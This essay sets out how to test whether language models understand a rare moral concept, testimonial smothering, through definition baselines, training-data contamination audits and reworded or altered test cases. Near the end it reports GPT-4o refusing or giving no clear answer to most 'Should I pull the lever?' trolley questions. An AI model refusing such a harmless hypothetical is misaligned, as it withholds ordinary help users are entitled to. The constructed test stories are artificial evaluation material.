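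That problem has largely disappeared in the best models. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) tested three recent models on 1,244 of these items. OpenAI's GPT-6-astra followed the new meaning on 99.8% of them, GPT-5.6-terra on 95.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on only 63.0%. A low baseline from DeepSeek would therefore be hard to interpret.

*Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) measured how a definition affects sentence completion. In one example, a model was told that "letter" means "mouse" and then completed a sentence about a cat's prey. Across 870 such word pairs, the instruction raised the average probability of the redefined word from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the ordinary completion from 18% to 2%.

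Replacing one word with another is much easier than applying a definition with several conditions and exceptions. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, tested models on the harder task using codebooks, the documents in which social scientists define their categories. One project's codebook counts rallies in support of a cause as protests and another excludes them, so a model that relies on its own idea of a protest will misclassify these rallies under one of the codebooks. When the researchers replaced the names of types of political violence with labels like LABEL_1, two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters did worse, even though they still had the definitions.

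They also added a rule that a category doesn't apply if the text mentions an elephant, and added an elephant to some of the texts. The models should have changed their answers only when both the rule and the elephant were present, but they did poorly at this. Adding a similarly arbitrary exclusion to a baseline prompt would show whether the model uses the definition it is given at all.

Mishra and colleagues tested whether models follow names or definitions by attaching each definition to another category's name. If the prompt gives the definition of a rally under the name "march", a model that follows the prompt should label a rally "march". Mistral-7B followed the new definitions in 3% to 13% of cases, depending on the dataset, and kept the original label in 21% to 56%. Most of its other answers matched neither. The much larger Llama-3.3-70B followed the definitions about a quarter of the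 time on two of the three datasets and never on the third. Training the smaller models on human-labelled examples made them keep the original labels more often.

This test is harsher than the baseline because the model has to set aside a real word's usual meaning, which an invented word doesn't have. It also covered only models that anyone can download, so its results are weak evidence about the systems that followed redefinitions almost perfectly.

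In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on models including GPT-4. When GPT-4 judged whether one sentence follows from another, swapping the definitions lowered its score only from 0.83 to 0.74, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On posts about mental health, its score fell from 0.35 to 0.17. They conclude from such drops that models generally prioritize the supplied definitions. But the scores appear to measure agreement with the original labels, in which case a model that followed every swapped definition would have scored below zero. GPT-4's score of 0.74 therefore suggests that it mostly kept the familiar meanings on the first task.

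GPT-4 also scored 0.83 on that task whether the definition of "entailment" was right or slightly wrong, with "possibly true" in place of "necessarily true". A model that already has a concept can ignore or correct a faulty definition, so giving it the real name with a definition is a poor way to measure what the definition contributes. Using an invented word instead makes the correction harder, unless the model still recognizes the concept.

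When a test keeps a concept's real name, how much a supplied definition adds depends on how much the name already tells the model. In a study by He and colleagues, four small models sorted political events into 15 kinds, scoring 0.457 with the names alone and 0.633 with a detailed codebook, where 1 is perfect. When the models only had to tell cooperation from conflict, the codebook raised the score from 0.893 to 0.914. Reversing the order of the codebook's entries changed 21% of the answers on the 15-kind task, so testers should also try a definition's conditions in different orders.

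*On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) reports that, for toxic language, the right definition raised average accuracy by about two points. Definitions, examples and automatically improved prompts together corrected only 34.8% of the errors that models made when given only the concept's name. The models were about as confident with a wrong definition as with the right one.

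Their study also gives some support to asking models for definitions. They had nine models explain toxicity or a related concept in their own words and compared each explanation with the definition behind a dataset. Models whose explanations were closer tended to do better on that dataset (a partial correlation of 0.41), but models that could reproduce more of its texts did not. A definition in the model's own words can therefore help in choosing between models, though it accounts for only about 17% of the variation that remains after allowing for differences between datasets.

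### What happens without the definition

Wu and Xiao mainly studied words that have a special meaning in one document or community. For example, one contract limits "Trademarks" to the names listed in an exhibit, and another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorized use of the Trademarks. When asked whether the distributor must report misuse of a similar name that isn't on the list, GPT-5.6-terra answered wrongly until it saw the definition.

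Their most controlled test used made-up vocabulary for a trading desk and a restaurant group, with four options per question. Without definitions, two models made these errors on the same 456 questions:

| Kind of word | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6-astra |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary word with a new meaning | 44.2% | 36.5% |
| Invented word | 25.3% | 12.7% |
| Ordinary word with its usual meaning | 14.8% | 4.2% |

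Ordinary words with new meanings caused more errors than words the models had never seen. Guessing among four options would give a 75% error rate, and both models did better than that on the invented words, so they must have worked out most of the answers from the surrounding text or from clues in the options. A high baseline on such questions would therefore reflect the text and those clues as well as the definition.

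Repeating the questions didn't help much. On a larger set of 761 questions, DeepSeek V4 Flash gave 229 wrong answers, and it repeated 93 of them in all ten further attempts. A majority vote left 142 wrong. For ordinary words with new meanings, the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

On those 761 questions, DeepSeek V4 Flash got 69.9% right without a definition and 96.6% with the one from the source. A short explanation that a model had drafted from the source worked nearly as well, at 94.9%. But with an explanation it had written from memory, DeepSeek got only 70.8%. The source's definition fixed 209 errors and introduced 6, while DeepSeek's own explanation fixed 86 and introduced 79.

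Matching words in the definition to words in the options probably doesn't explain this. On 180 questions where a check for shared words found that the notes didn't single out any option, accuracy rose from 61.7% to 91.1% with the source's definition and fell to 54.4% with the model's own.

On 1,500 questions about real contracts, which were harder, giving GPT-5.6-terra the definitions raised its accuracy from 78.7% to 84.0%. It corrected 163 errors but made 83 new ones. Some contract definitions refer to exhibits or other clauses that the model didn't see. The researchers also tested glossaries from Reddit communities and the documentation of a cryptocurrency exchange. The source's own entries produced larger gains there, but the models that wrote those questions had also seen the entries.

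The main weakness is that a model drafted the answer keys. Two other models checked 20 questions from each collection, and both confirmed the key for 18 of the made-up vocabulary questions, 13 from contracts, 5 from the exchange and 3 from Reddit. One of the researchers then reviewed 27 questions, 17 of them chosen because the checking models had disagreed. He found support for 10 keys and judged 14 questions to be invalid or impossible to settle from the source. That sample was meant to include problems, so it doesn't give an overall error rate. Most of the other keys have had no human review. The results for the made-up vocabulary are the most trustworthy.

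### Community terms built from ordinary words

Many minority moral concepts have names made of ordinary words. Among activists, *calling in* means raising a harm with the person who caused it, privately and with some care, but in most English text the phrase has its usual meaning, as in calling in sick. In Dotson's sense, *testimonial smothering* means that a speaker limits her own testimony, though the name sounds like something a listener does to her. Wu and Xiao's results suggest that a model unsure of the special meaning will fall back on the usual one, and that neither repeated questions nor stated confidence will reliably expose the mistake. *KoAGE* (2026), a study of new Korean words, found that a model can keep its existing analysis of a familiar word even when given a correct definition, though the task was to identify how speakers had formed the word.

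Wu and Xiao invented their vocabulary for the test, so no model could have remembered the right meanings. This limits the comparison because Dotson's definition has been public since 2011, and a model may give a good account of it on its own.

To check whether a model's own definition of testimonial smothering is as usable as the published one, a tester can ask the model for its definition, put it under an invented word and run the baseline again. The two definitions are equally usable if the scores match. A much lower score for the model's definition means it is missing something that matters, even if a grader would accept it.

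### Three cases of testimonial smothering

For the baseline prompt, a tester might write that a speaker *velmers* when she leaves something out because her audience has shown her that it can't follow this content or notice its own failure to follow. Saying it must also be risky for her, and the audience's failure must come, or seem to come, from a lasting gap in knowledge that does harm in the situation. Someone who knows Dotson's article should check the wording, since a careless paraphrase would change the baseline.

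The model then judges three stories:

- **The clinic.** This is the earlier story of the woman who tells her doctor about her headaches but not the beatings, with the missing details filled in. Her husband has threatened to take the children if she tells anyone, and the doctor often tells patients that all couples fight and it blows over.
- **The inquiry.** A nurse begins telling a hospital inquiry about racist abuse by her supervisor, and she means to tell them everything. The chairman says that such complaints are always exaggerated and switches off her microphone.
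- **The new job.** A Black engineer left two firms where colleagues refused to believe her accounts of racist remarks and a manager punished her for complaining. In her first week at a third firm, her white teammates ask why she moved. They have never discussed race with her. She says she wanted a shorter commute.

The clinic case meets every condition in the definition, so the baseline reader should say that the woman velmers. If a model gives the same verdict when the real name is used, that is therefore little evidence that it has the concept.

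At the inquiry, the chairman silences the nurse, but she leaves nothing out herself, so the baseline reader should answer no. The real name suggests yes, because the chairman has smothered her testimony in the everyday sense. If a model answers yes when given only the real name and no once it has the definition, it was probably relying on the ordinary meaning. If it answers no from the start, it is applying the requirement that the speaker limit her own testimony, but it could do that from a memorized definition.

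The case of the new job is harder. A literal reader will say that the engineer doesn't velm, because these teammates haven't shown her anything yet. People who use the concept might reply that she learned at two earlier firms what to expect from audiences like this one. If the people who write the answer key agree on that reply and mark the case as smothering, the baseline reader gets it wrong, and a model that gets it right under the real name must be using something besides the literal definition.

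The model might still simply be answering yes whenever a marginalized speaker holds something back. To rule this out, the test needs a companion story in which the engineer has the same history and gives the same answer, but really did move for the shorter commute.

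## Checking what the model has already read

The definition-only baseline shows which cases a reader could solve from Dotson's conditions alone, but not whether a model has already read those conditions or the clinic story with its verdict. To find that out, a tester has to look for those texts.

How much a tester can find depends on what the developer releases. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its Olmo models, so anyone can search it. Other developers, such as Alibaba with its Qwen models, let people download a model but keep the data private. With the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, a tester usually sees only the model's answers. The audit has the same five steps in all three cases, but what they can prove differs from case to case.

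| Step | Open training data | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| List the texts that define or illustrate the concept | Gives the tester search terms | Also shows what the model could have read |
| Search for exact copies | Shows whether the training data contains the wording | Shows only whether the wording was on the public web |
| Search for the same content in other words | Finds rewordings in whatever part of the data the tester can afford to process | Finds rewordings on the public web |
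| Probe the model's memory | Shows what the model can reproduce, though a failure proves little | The same, and often the only direct evidence |
| Compare dates | Seldom needed | Rules out texts written after the training data ends |

The list should include the founding paper, encyclopedia articles, later papers that restate the definition, teaching materials, blog posts and earlier tests. For each text, the tester records the wording of the definition, every case with its verdict, and the date any version first became public. The tester then notes which published case, if any, each planned test item comes from.

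### Searching for exact copies

An *exact duplicate* is a training text that contains a test item word for word, apart from formatting. The usual way to find one is to cut the item into overlapping runs of *n* words or word pieces, called *n-grams*, and calculate

*η* = (number of the item's n-grams that occur in the data) / (number of n-grams in the item).

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) counted a text as unseen only if fewer than 20% of its 13-grams occurred in the training data. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used strings of 50 characters instead. It classed an item as clean if fewer than 20% of its strings occurred in the data, dirty if at least 80% did, and suspicious in between.

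This measure can miss copies that have been lightly reworded. A story of 100 words contains 88 runs of 13 words, and changing every thirteenth word alters all of them. A low *η* therefore rules out only close copies, although a high *η* is still good evidence of a copy.

Searching trillions of words for each run would take far too long without an index. A search engine called infini-gram builds one in advance by listing every position in the text and sorting the positions by the text that starts there, as in a dictionary, so that all occurrences of a phrase are next to each other. Xu and colleagues built a compressed version and indexed 46 terabytes of text, which anyone can search through a web page. The index covers two published training collections and three 2025 snapshots from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use.

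In one of those collections, DCLM-baseline, they found that 27.7% of the sampled MMLU exam questions were dirty. Across all the tests they checked, 82.6% of the dirty items in that collection appeared with the correct answer in the test's format, and 10.9% appeared with no answer. This difference matters for a concept test because a model can't remember the verdict on a story from a copy that doesn't include it.

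Some items had leaked because papers and blogs quoted them as examples. Published moral cases spread the same way, since authors who apply a concept tend to retell its standard cases. The results of such checks also go out of date. The two older collections contained none of the 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics contest, but a web snapshot from January 2025 contained three of them.

For a closed model, a match in Common Crawl shows only that the developer could have used the text. Finding no match is even weaker evidence, because developers may also train on books and journal articles that no public crawl contains.

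Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built *OLMoTrace* for Olmo models. It works in the opposite direction, from the model's answer back to the training data. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the data, keeps those made up of the rarest words, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. A tester can give it the model's definition of testimonial smothering and see which documents share its unusual phrases. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) describes SimpleTrace, a batch version that a tester could use to trace hundreds of definitions at once.

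Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't prove the document caused the answer. Small changes can also hide the source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming the variables in a piece of code broke the matches into short fragments shared by many documents, and the true source no longer ranked first.

Verdicts are especially hard to trace. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to moral judgements by a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model. About 86% of the copied text was in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and 1% in its verdict. The share for verdicts may be low because they are usually only a few words long. A model could remember a verdict without producing a stretch of text long enough to match.

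### Searching for the same content in other words

A *semantic duplicate* is a training text that has the same content as a test item in different words. To find one, a tester can use an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two lists **a** and **b** is usually the cosine of the angle between them, (**a**·**b**)/(|**a**||**b**|), which is 1 when they point the same way. Texts that only share a topic can also have a high cosine, so a person or another language model has to read the closest matches and judge whether they are duplicates.

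Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, did this for the training data of Olmo 3. They embedded a random 1% of the pretraining data and all the data from later training stages, about 260 gigabytes in total, which took two days on eight high-end processors. They compared these texts with four tests:

- MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises
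- CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems
- MuSR, from which they used murder mysteries with two suspects
- ZebraLogic, a set of logic grid puzzles

For the two programming tests, one of Google's Gemini models judged the closest matches and a stronger one rechecked those it flagged. Every MBPP exercise and 75.9% of the CodeForces problems had at least one semantic duplicate. The researchers found none for the murder mysteries, but they found exact duplicates of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test, an error the Olmo team has since fixed.

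The researchers then tried published methods for removing test items from training data on their confirmed duplicate pairs. The most effective, a 50-character match used for GPT-4, removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.3% of the MBPP pairs. All the methods together removed 10.9% and 0.6%. The Olmo team had already filtered its data for overlaps with tests, so the duplicates that were easiest to detect may have been gone before the search began. Even so, a developer's statement that it removed test items from its data is almost no evidence that it removed reworded ones.

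Spiesberger and colleagues describe their prevalence figures as lower bounds, partly because the judge missed some real duplicates, including 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which the training problem was a more general version of the test problem. But the judge also raised false alarms, which inflate the figures. When the researchers checked it against their own labels, it called 4.5% of unrelated MBPP pairs duplicates. If such errors were independent, an exercise with no duplicates would still have a 99% chance that at least one of 100 matches would be wrongly called a duplicate.

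The MBPP result probably holds despite this problem. The researchers estimated that 40% of the closest 0.1% of matches were duplicates, far more than false alarms would produce, and the stronger judge removed some errors. But a tester who reports that an item has "at least one" duplicate should read that duplicate.

Their definition of a duplicate is also broad, since a training problem counts if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test problem. One MBPP exercise asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any part of a string. Its listed duplicate asks for the largest sum of a run of neighboring numbers in a list, because the same method solves both. Pairs like this, with different problems and the same solution, made up 43% of a sample of MBPP duplicates and 63% of the CodeForces ones.

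For a moral concept, this definition would count too many texts as duplicates. Suppose a model has read the clinic story and then judges a new one about a tenant who tells a housing officer about the damp but not about her landlord's threats. A concept test is partly meant to measure whether the model can apply the idea from the first story to the second. A tester should count a text as a semantic duplicate only if it retells the same case, with the same facts bearing on the verdict.

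### How an unseen item can still be contaminated

Spiesberger and colleagues also measured how much duplicates raise scores. They trained Olmo 3 further on duplicates of half of the 250 murder mysteries, with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, and tested it on both halves. Training on either exact or semantic duplicates raised its accuracy from 66% to between 86% and 88%, and accuracy was the same on both halves. Training on the most similar texts that weren't duplicates made little difference.

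The gain was just as large on unseen mysteries, so memory of particular answers can't explain it. The model must have learned something that works for this type of mystery, perhaps how these computer-generated stories hint at the culprit. But its accuracy on another set of detective puzzles, True Detective, stayed at about 28%. The researchers call this *shallow generalization*, meaning that training on duplicates of some test items improves performance on the test's other items but not on related tests.

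They also tried a more realistic dose. In the MBPP search, about 4 in 10,000 training examples were duplicates of any given exercise. They took 10,000 ordinary training examples and replaced 500 with semantic duplicates of 125 mysteries, four for each. After ten passes through the data, three models had these scores on the other 125 mysteries:

| Model | Trained without duplicates | Trained with semantic duplicates | Difference |
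|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 11.4 points |

The number of duplicates is realistic for each mystery, but together they made up 5% of the training examples, a large share for murder mysteries. The duplication rate also comes from basic Python exercises, which are far more common online than worked cases of testimonial smothering. For Olmo 3, the difference appeared only after the fifth pass, and about half of it came from the model trained without duplicates getting worse.

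Suppose many published stories of testimonial smothering follow one plan: a woman from a marginalized group meets an official, he makes a dismissive remark, and she decides to leave something out. A model could learn that this plan goes with the answer "yes". If a tester writes a new story on the same plan, a search will find no copy or rewording of it, but the model can still answer correctly from the plan alone, which inflates its score. Searching for duplicates can't detect this, so the tester also has to compare the test's format with the formats of published cases.

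Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a second test from the same field, on which the model scores well above chance. Someone testing for a concept could also write some of the cases as letters, meeting minutes or dialogues. If the model does well only on short stories in the familiar form, it has probably learned that form rather than the concept.

The evidence for shallow generalization is limited. The experiments used code and puzzles, whose answers don't depend on anyone's moral judgement, and models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. The comparison tests were weak too. Guessing gets about 24% on True Detective, so the test may be too hard for a model that scores 28% to show any improvement. ZebraLogic's comparison test was about science, and semantic duplicates barely helped on ZebraLogic itself. Semantic duplicates of MBPP items also raised accuracy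 on the comparison test, from 55% to 67%, so that gain wasn't shallow. The size of the effect for moral cases is still unknown.

### Probing the model's memory

A *completion probe* gives the model the opening of a text and compares its continuation with the real one. It requires only the model's outputs, so it works on closed models. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, sampled many continuations of each text and measured how much of their wording matched the original. They favor scoring by the best match, since a model is unlikely to reproduce a long passage by chance.

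They tested the method on Wikipedia passages that GPT-3.5 had probably read and others written too late for it to have read. The standard measure for such a method is the *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen text from the training data scores higher than a randomly chosen text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. The method reached about 0.64 and was harder to use on newer models such as GPT-4o.

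A model may fail the probe because its developer trained it not to reproduce text, so failure doesn't show that the model hasn't read the passage. Success is more informative if the continuation was hard to guess. The clinic story's continuation is roughly predictable, so the tester should end the prompt just before an arbitrary detail, such as a name or a number. Running the probe on similar new stories written for the test shows how often the model guesses such details by luck.

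*Membership inference* is the task of determining whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Most methods use the probability that the model assigns to each successive word, because training on a text makes its words more probable. These probabilities are available for any downloadable model but often not for closed ones. Simple texts also get high probabilities, so the stronger methods compare the model's probabilities with those from a similar model that wasn't trained on the text.

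These methods are poor at judging individual texts. Shi and colleagues tested 18 of them on Olmo 2 models, and the best had an average AUC of 0.68. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 small models for comparison, more than any ordinary tester could afford. Under normal training conditions, their AUC still stayed below 0.7. They also found no correlation between how well the method identified a text and how easily the model could be made to reproduce it, so a completion probe and membership inference can give different results for the same text even when both are working properly.

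The cleanest evidence on detecting what a model has read comes from *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026). They reran a late stage of training for a small Olmo 2 model, adding one document chosen at random from each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents, mostly scientific papers, Wikipedia pages and forum posts. The official model, trained on otherwise identical data, provided a nearly perfect comparison. When set to wrongly flag 1% of unread documents, their main method flagged only 3.8% of the documents the model had read once. At that rate, if a model had read all 30 cases in a concept test once, the method would flag about one of them.

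Training data is easier to detect when the model has read a text several times or when many texts are tested together. When Banaei and colleagues inserted scientific papers several times, they could identify most of them after somewhere between four and eight exposures. With single exposures, they needed 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection. *Excess Separability* (2026) credits Maini and colleagues with the underlying idea that weak evidence about single items adds up over a set. But the test needs an unread partner for every text and a closely related model for comparison. When the comparison model was an earlier public version of the same model, the number of pairs needed rose from 13 to 87.

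A text can also appear to have been in the training data because the model has read others on the same topic. In the same experiment, training on the inserted papers also made other scientific papers more probable, and this general rise was larger than the extra rise for the particular papers the model had read. A model that has read one article on testimonial smothering may therefore assign a higher probability to another article on the subject. Rewording makes it even harder to tell what the model has read. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a lightly modified text no longer matches the original string but can keep its content.

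### Comparing publication dates with the training cutoff

Developers usually state a *training cutoff*, the date when a model's training data ends. For closed models, the most reliable way to show that a model didn't read a story in training is to show that the story was written after that date. The tester still has to check whether later training stages may have included newer text, whether the model can look up the story through web search during the test, and when the story first appeared. A case published in 2026 may retell one from 2014, so the list records the first public version. If a story dates from before the cutoff, the model could have read it, but the date doesn't prove that it did.

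Treating the difference between a model's accuracy on cases from before and after the cutoff as the effect of memory is risky, because the two sets of cases may differ in other ways. Several studies of membership inference had used dates to separate texts that a model had read from texts it hadn't. *SoK* (2024) reports that a program that only counted words, without using the model, could often tell the two groups apart, mainly from the years they mentioned. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024), a similar program scored an AUC of 0.753 on scientific papers split by date, against 0.745 for a published method that did use the model.

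Newer moral cases may likewise differ from older ones in setting, style or difficulty. If recent papers on testimonial smothering are mostly about online moderation and older ones about courts and clinics, a model might score lower on the recent cases for reasons unrelated to memory.

### When one article supplies most of the text

A tester can read most of the relevant texts for a concept as rare as testimonial smothering, and many of them may be copies of one encyclopedia article. This makes some steps of the audit easier and others nearly useless.

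Searching for a concept's exact name is the most useful step when the name is distinctive. Few texts contain "testimonial smothering" unless they discuss the concept. Many pages containing "ubuntu" are about the operating system, so a tester should search for the concept's slogan instead. A search by name also misses texts that describe a standard case without naming the concept.

A random sample of the training data will probably miss an article about a rare concept. If the article appears in 12 places in the full data, a 1% sample has an 89% chance of containing none of them (0.99<sup>12</sup>). Spiesberger and colleagues could rely on a sample because Python exercises are very common. For a rare concept, the tester should search all the data for the name, then use embeddings and a judge on the documents that contain it.

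Evaluators need to count the copies of each text, because Banaei and colleagues' results suggest that an article copied on eight sites is much more likely to leave a detectable trace than a journal paper that appears once, although they studied only one small model. Developers often remove repeated pages before training, so the model may have read far fewer copies than there are on the web. Copies also don't count as separate texts in a test of a whole collection, and a rare concept may not have 13 independent texts.

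### Measuring the overlap between a definition and an article

To find out whether a model is reciting the article, the tester turns off web search and asks for a definition of the concept in, say, 20 fresh conversations. Wikipedia keeps old versions of its articles, so the tester can compare these definitions with the version that was online before the cutoff. Hallinan and colleagues' coverage measure suits this well. For an article *A*, a definition *D* and a minimum length *L*,

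Cov<sub>*L*</sub>(*A*, *D*) = (words of *D* that lie in a run of at least *L* words also found in *A*) / (all words of *D*).

Suppose the article reads "Testimonial smothering occurs when a speaker limits her own testimony because her audience is unwilling or unable to understand it." The model answers "Testimonial smothering happens when a speaker limits her own testimony because the audience cannot understand it." With *L* = 5, the only shared run long enough to count is the eight words from "when" to "because". The answer has 16 words, so its coverage is 50%. A smaller *L* picks up ordinary phrases and a larger one misses copied text that has been lightly edited, so several values are worth trying.

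Coverage is hard to interpret without a comparison, because any two good definitions share some wording. One comparison is with definitions that people who know the concept write without looking anything up. If their coverage is around 15% and the model's is 50%, the model's definition probably comes from the article or from a text that shares its wording.

Another comparison uses a version of the article that editors rewrote after the cutoff. Hallinan and colleagues built a test set from old and new versions of Wikipedia summaries to keep the topic the same. If the editors changed only the wording and the model's definitions are much closer to the old version, knowledge of the concept can't easily explain the difference.

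Some of the overlap may come from Dotson, since an article about her concept will quote her. To measure how much the model's output shares with the article in particular, the tester can ignore runs of words that also appear in her paper. If the tester only wants to know whether the model is reciting the definition, regardless of the source, they should keep those runs.

Coverage can be low even when the model has memorized a definition, because the model can paraphrase it. The tester should therefore also compare which conditions each text includes, in what order, with which examples, and above all which errors each contains. If a model asked for every condition of testimonial smothering keeps leaving out pernicious ignorance, as Joly Chock and Matheson's summary does, it may have learned the concept from that summary or one like it, even if the two texts never share five words in a row.

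## Rewording known cases and changing the fact that decides them

If an audit shows that a model has probably read a published case and its verdict, the tester can throw the case out. For a concept as rare as testimonial smothering, throwing cases out soon leaves very few. The tester can instead keep the case and write two new versions of it.

A *reworded case* is a published case retold in other words with every fact that bears on the verdict kept, so the correct verdict stays the same. An *altered case* is a published case with one deciding fact changed so that the correct verdict reverses. A model that knows only the original wording should do worse on the reworded case than on the original. A model that remembers the story and repeats its verdict will get the altered case wrong.

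Without reworded or altered versions, a famous case may not distinguish between models. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) gave five leading models the classic trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley from five workers to one. All five answered that pulling the lever was permissible and described their reasoning as utilitarian. Their agreement may come from similar reasoning or from training on the same discussions of the problem.

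### Writing the two versions

Both versions start from a list of the facts that affect the verdict. For testimonial smothering, the list needs to include Dotson's three conditions, what the speaker leaves out, and why. Someone who uses the concept should check the list, because users may care about something the published definition doesn't mention.

To write the reworded case:

1. Write the story from the list, without looking at the original, so that its phrases don't carry over.
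2. Keep the narrator, the question and the answer options the same, because a change in any of them can change a model's verdict.
3. Measure how much wording the two versions share, for instance with the coverage formula for recited definitions, and rewrite any long run of shared words.
4. Give the new version to two people who know the concept but haven't seen the list. Ask them for a verdict and the facts behind it, then compare those facts with the list.

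The last step catches facts that the writer accidentally dropped. If the woman hints that things are bad at home in the original case but only chats about her family in the reworded one, the reworded case no longer shows her trying to raise a problem, and the doctor's dismissive reply means something different.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, ran a check of this kind on dilemmas that one of Google's Gemini models had rewritten. Two reviewers read 100 of them, and both judged that every one kept the core conflict. The true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, since a sample of 100 would then have a 5% chance of containing no failures. Someone with 30 reworded cases can simply have people read them all. The researchers also left Gemini out of the models they tested, in case it judged its own writing differently.

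To write the altered case:

1. Choose a fact on the list that the verdict depends on.
2. Change that fact, and otherwise only what has to change for the story to make sense.
3. State the new fact in a full clause, so that a reader can't mistake it for a slip.
4. Show only the altered version to people who know the concept, and keep it if they agree on the opposite verdict. If they disagree, the story belongs with the boundary cases, which need different scoring.
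5. Search for the altered version as well, because someone may have published it.

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, gave similar instructions to 17 people who altered children's puzzles and simple arithmetic problems. Each new problem had to require a different method, have only one reasonable answer and look as much like the original as possible. In one original problem, the solver has to work out when two cars that start 300 km apart and drive toward each other will meet. In the altered version, the cars drive away from each other and never meet.

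People can easily overestimate how much an alteration changes the verdict. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) took 30 short descriptions of good or bad behavior from earlier studies and changed a few words in each. These changes were alterations in the sense used here because they changed the meaning, although the paper calls the new versions reworded. The researchers had 374 people rate either the originals or the new versions on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical).

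The average rating moved by 2.20 points, a large shift on that scale. But in the published ratings for each item, the rating changed sign for only 8 of the 30 items. Driving an hour out of one's way to pick up a friend scored 3.14, for example, and driving *a second* out of one's way scored 3.01. Schröder and colleagues didn't need reversals for their purpose, but a concept tester who assumed that every change reversed the verdict would have the wrong answer for most of the altered items.

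### One case in three versions

The clinic story can supply a full set:

- **Original.** A woman sees her doctor about headaches. Her husband beats her, and he has threatened to take the children if she tells anyone. When she hints that things are bad at home, the doctor tells her what he tells many patients, that all couples fight and it blows over. She decides that he wouldn't understand, so she describes the headaches and doesn't mention the beatings.
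- **Reworded.** Migraines have brought Mrs. Hale to the surgery. She lives with a man who hits her, and he has warned that she will lose her son and daughter if word gets out. She starts to say that home has been difficult. The GP gives his stock answer, which is that every marriage has its rows and they pass. He clearly can't take this in, she thinks. She explains where the pain is and when it comes on, and leaves her husband out of it.
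- **Altered.** This version matches the original up to the last sentence, which now reads: "She decides that he wouldn't understand, but she tells him about the beatings anyway."

| Fact that bears on the verdict | Original | Reworded | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking is risky for her | Her husband would take the children | She would lose her son and daughter | As in the original |
| The doctor shows her that he can't take it in | "All couples fight" | "Every marriage has its rows" | As in the original |
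| His failure comes from a lasting, harmful gap in knowledge | He tells many patients this | It is his stock answer | As in the original |
| She leaves something out because of this | She doesn't mention the beatings | She leaves her husband out of it | **She tells him everything** |
| Is it testimonial smothering? | Yes | Yes | No |

No article tells the clinic story in these words, so no model can have memorized this wording. When an article narrates a case in full, the tester should use the article's text as the original.

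The altered case is easy for anyone who reads to the end, because a speaker who says everything hasn't limited her testimony. The verdict is the same on every reading of Dotson's conditions, so a wrong answer would be hard to blame on the answer key.

Other plausible changes work less well. If the tester deletes the husband's threat, the verdict may not change, because the husband is violent and telling the doctor may still be dangerous.

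Suppose instead that the doctor asks whether anyone is hurting her and explains how he could help. She no longer has reason to think he wouldn't understand, so the tester has to give her another reason for keeping quiet, such as a fear that her husband will see her medical notes. This version requires two changes to the text, but it is worth including because she still hides the beatings. A model that answers yes whenever a woman conceals violence from a doctor would get it wrong, even though it would get the simpler alteration right.

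A model might also switch its answer just because the story differs from a familiar version. To detect this, the tester can add a version with an equally small change that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as back pain in place of headaches.

### What rewording removes

Naming a case and describing it can produce very different answers. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) had asked two of OpenAI's models about the trolley problem by name, without describing it. GPT-4o endorsed pulling the lever much less often than o1-mini, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and they asked whether better reasoning makes models more utilitarian. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the experiment in March 2026 with several new prompts. GPT-4o answered each of these 100 times:

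| How the prompt gives the case | Question | Yes | No | Refusal or no clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | Should I pull the lever? | 14% | 17% | 69% |
| Name only | Should you pull the lever? | 38% | 59% | 3% |
| Name only | Is it morally permissible to pull the lever? | 99% | 1% | 0% |
| Full description | Should I pull the lever? | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Himmelreich concludes that asking for advice with "Should I" kept the yes rate low by triggering safety refusals. The model answered yes 99% of the time when the prompt named the case and asked what was permissible, so the name by itself didn't prevent a yes. Comparing only the first and last rows could suggest instead that describing the case made the difference.

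Refusals can't fully explain the low rates, because GPT-4o almost always gave a clear answer, usually no, when asked "Should you pull the lever?" The rates were low only when the prompt both used the name and asked what someone should do.

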